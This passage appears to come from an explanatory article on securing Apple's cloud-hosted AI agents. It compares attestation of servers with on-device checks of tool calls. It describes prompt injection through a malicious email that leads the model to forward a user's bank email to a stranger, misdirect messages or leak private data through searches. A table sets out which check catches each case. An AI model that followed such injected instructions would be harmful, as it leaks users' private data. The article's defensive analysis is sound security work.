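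The model then reads the stranger's email and follows the instructions in it. Protected hardware doesn't prevent this. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that a model performs the same calculation in a protected environment as on an ordinary server. The malicious email was part of the data the phone was supposed to send, so encryption kept it intact along with the rest.

The phone receives a tool call to forward the bank's email to the stranger. The call is authentic as far as attestation can establish, since it came from the right model, running approved software on a certified machine. If the phone repeated the attestation, the server would pass again. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which studies agents on supercomputers, calls such an agent a "hijacked authorized agent" because its credentials are still valid.

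An action check on the phone should stop this changed action, because the user asked only for a summary. In Siri AI, that check is the risk evaluation that runs before an app acts. In another company's app, the developer has to write the check. That will matter more as apps adopt the cloud model, which Apple now offers to developers for features that "rely on making lots of tool calls".

The phone is also a good place to check tool calls, because it decrypts the model's reply and has the full call in readable form before acting on it. *Attestation is All You Need* points out that network security tools have trouble interpreting data that an agent sends to its model over an encrypted connection. A company that monitors its employees' traffic would find only encrypted messages between the phone and Apple.

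The phone uses attestation to check the server's hardware and software before it uploads anything. After the reply arrives, it runs the action check, which is based on the call and what the user asked for.

| What goes wrong | Attestation | Action check on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs software that is missing from the log | Fails, so the phone sends nothing | Not needed |
| Approved software leaks the data it receives | Passes | Receives no tool call |
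| An intruder uses a flaw in approved software to forge a tool call | Passes | Can block a call that doesn't fit the request |
| An email leads the model to request an action the user did not ask for | Passes | Can block it |
| An email leads the model to send the right message to the wrong address | Passes | Can block it if the phone knows where the address came from |
| An email leads the model to put private data into a search that runs in the data centre | Passes | Receives no tool call |

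An action check cannot make up for missing attestation, because it cannot retrieve emails that the phone has already sent to an attacker's server. A successful attestation does not justify a more lenient action check either, because the injected email has the same effect on an uncompromised server. Attestation also does not address Matthew Green's objection that an agent may send private facts out even when the server works as promised.

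### Tools that run inside the data centre

Neither check helps in the case described in the table's last row. That case may account for a growing share of requests, because Apple has begun to coordinate some of the work among its own servers. The July contents page recorded by ConductAtlas lists a "PCC Agent", which coordinates tool calls across several servers, and a "Multi-Turn Agent", which handles longer conversations and keeps limited information from one request to the next. An instruction from a malicious email could presumably remain in such a conversation for several rounds and lead to tool calls that never reach the phone.

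Attestation extends to these extra servers. Each server checks the others before passing data on, so the phone does not have to verify each one itself. This keeps the data on approved machines, but it does not show whether a particular tool call serves the user.

For calls that stay in the data centre, the action check has to run there too. Attestation could be useful for this check in a way it isn't for the model, because a check made of ordinary code behaves predictably. Researchers could study the published version and confirm, for example, that it never puts text from an email into an outside search. Before sending the emails, the phone could verify that the server was running this version. It could also send the user's request separately from the emails, so the check would have a copy that no email could have altered.

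Apple already limits what some of these calls can reveal. The contents page lists private information retrieval for some lookups outside the protected servers. This cryptographic method gets a record from a database without revealing to the database's owner which record it was. An injected instruction could still trigger the lookup, but the owner would learn nothing from the choice of record. The method needs a database built for it, so it cannot protect a visit to an ordinary website, where the choice of page can still leak information.
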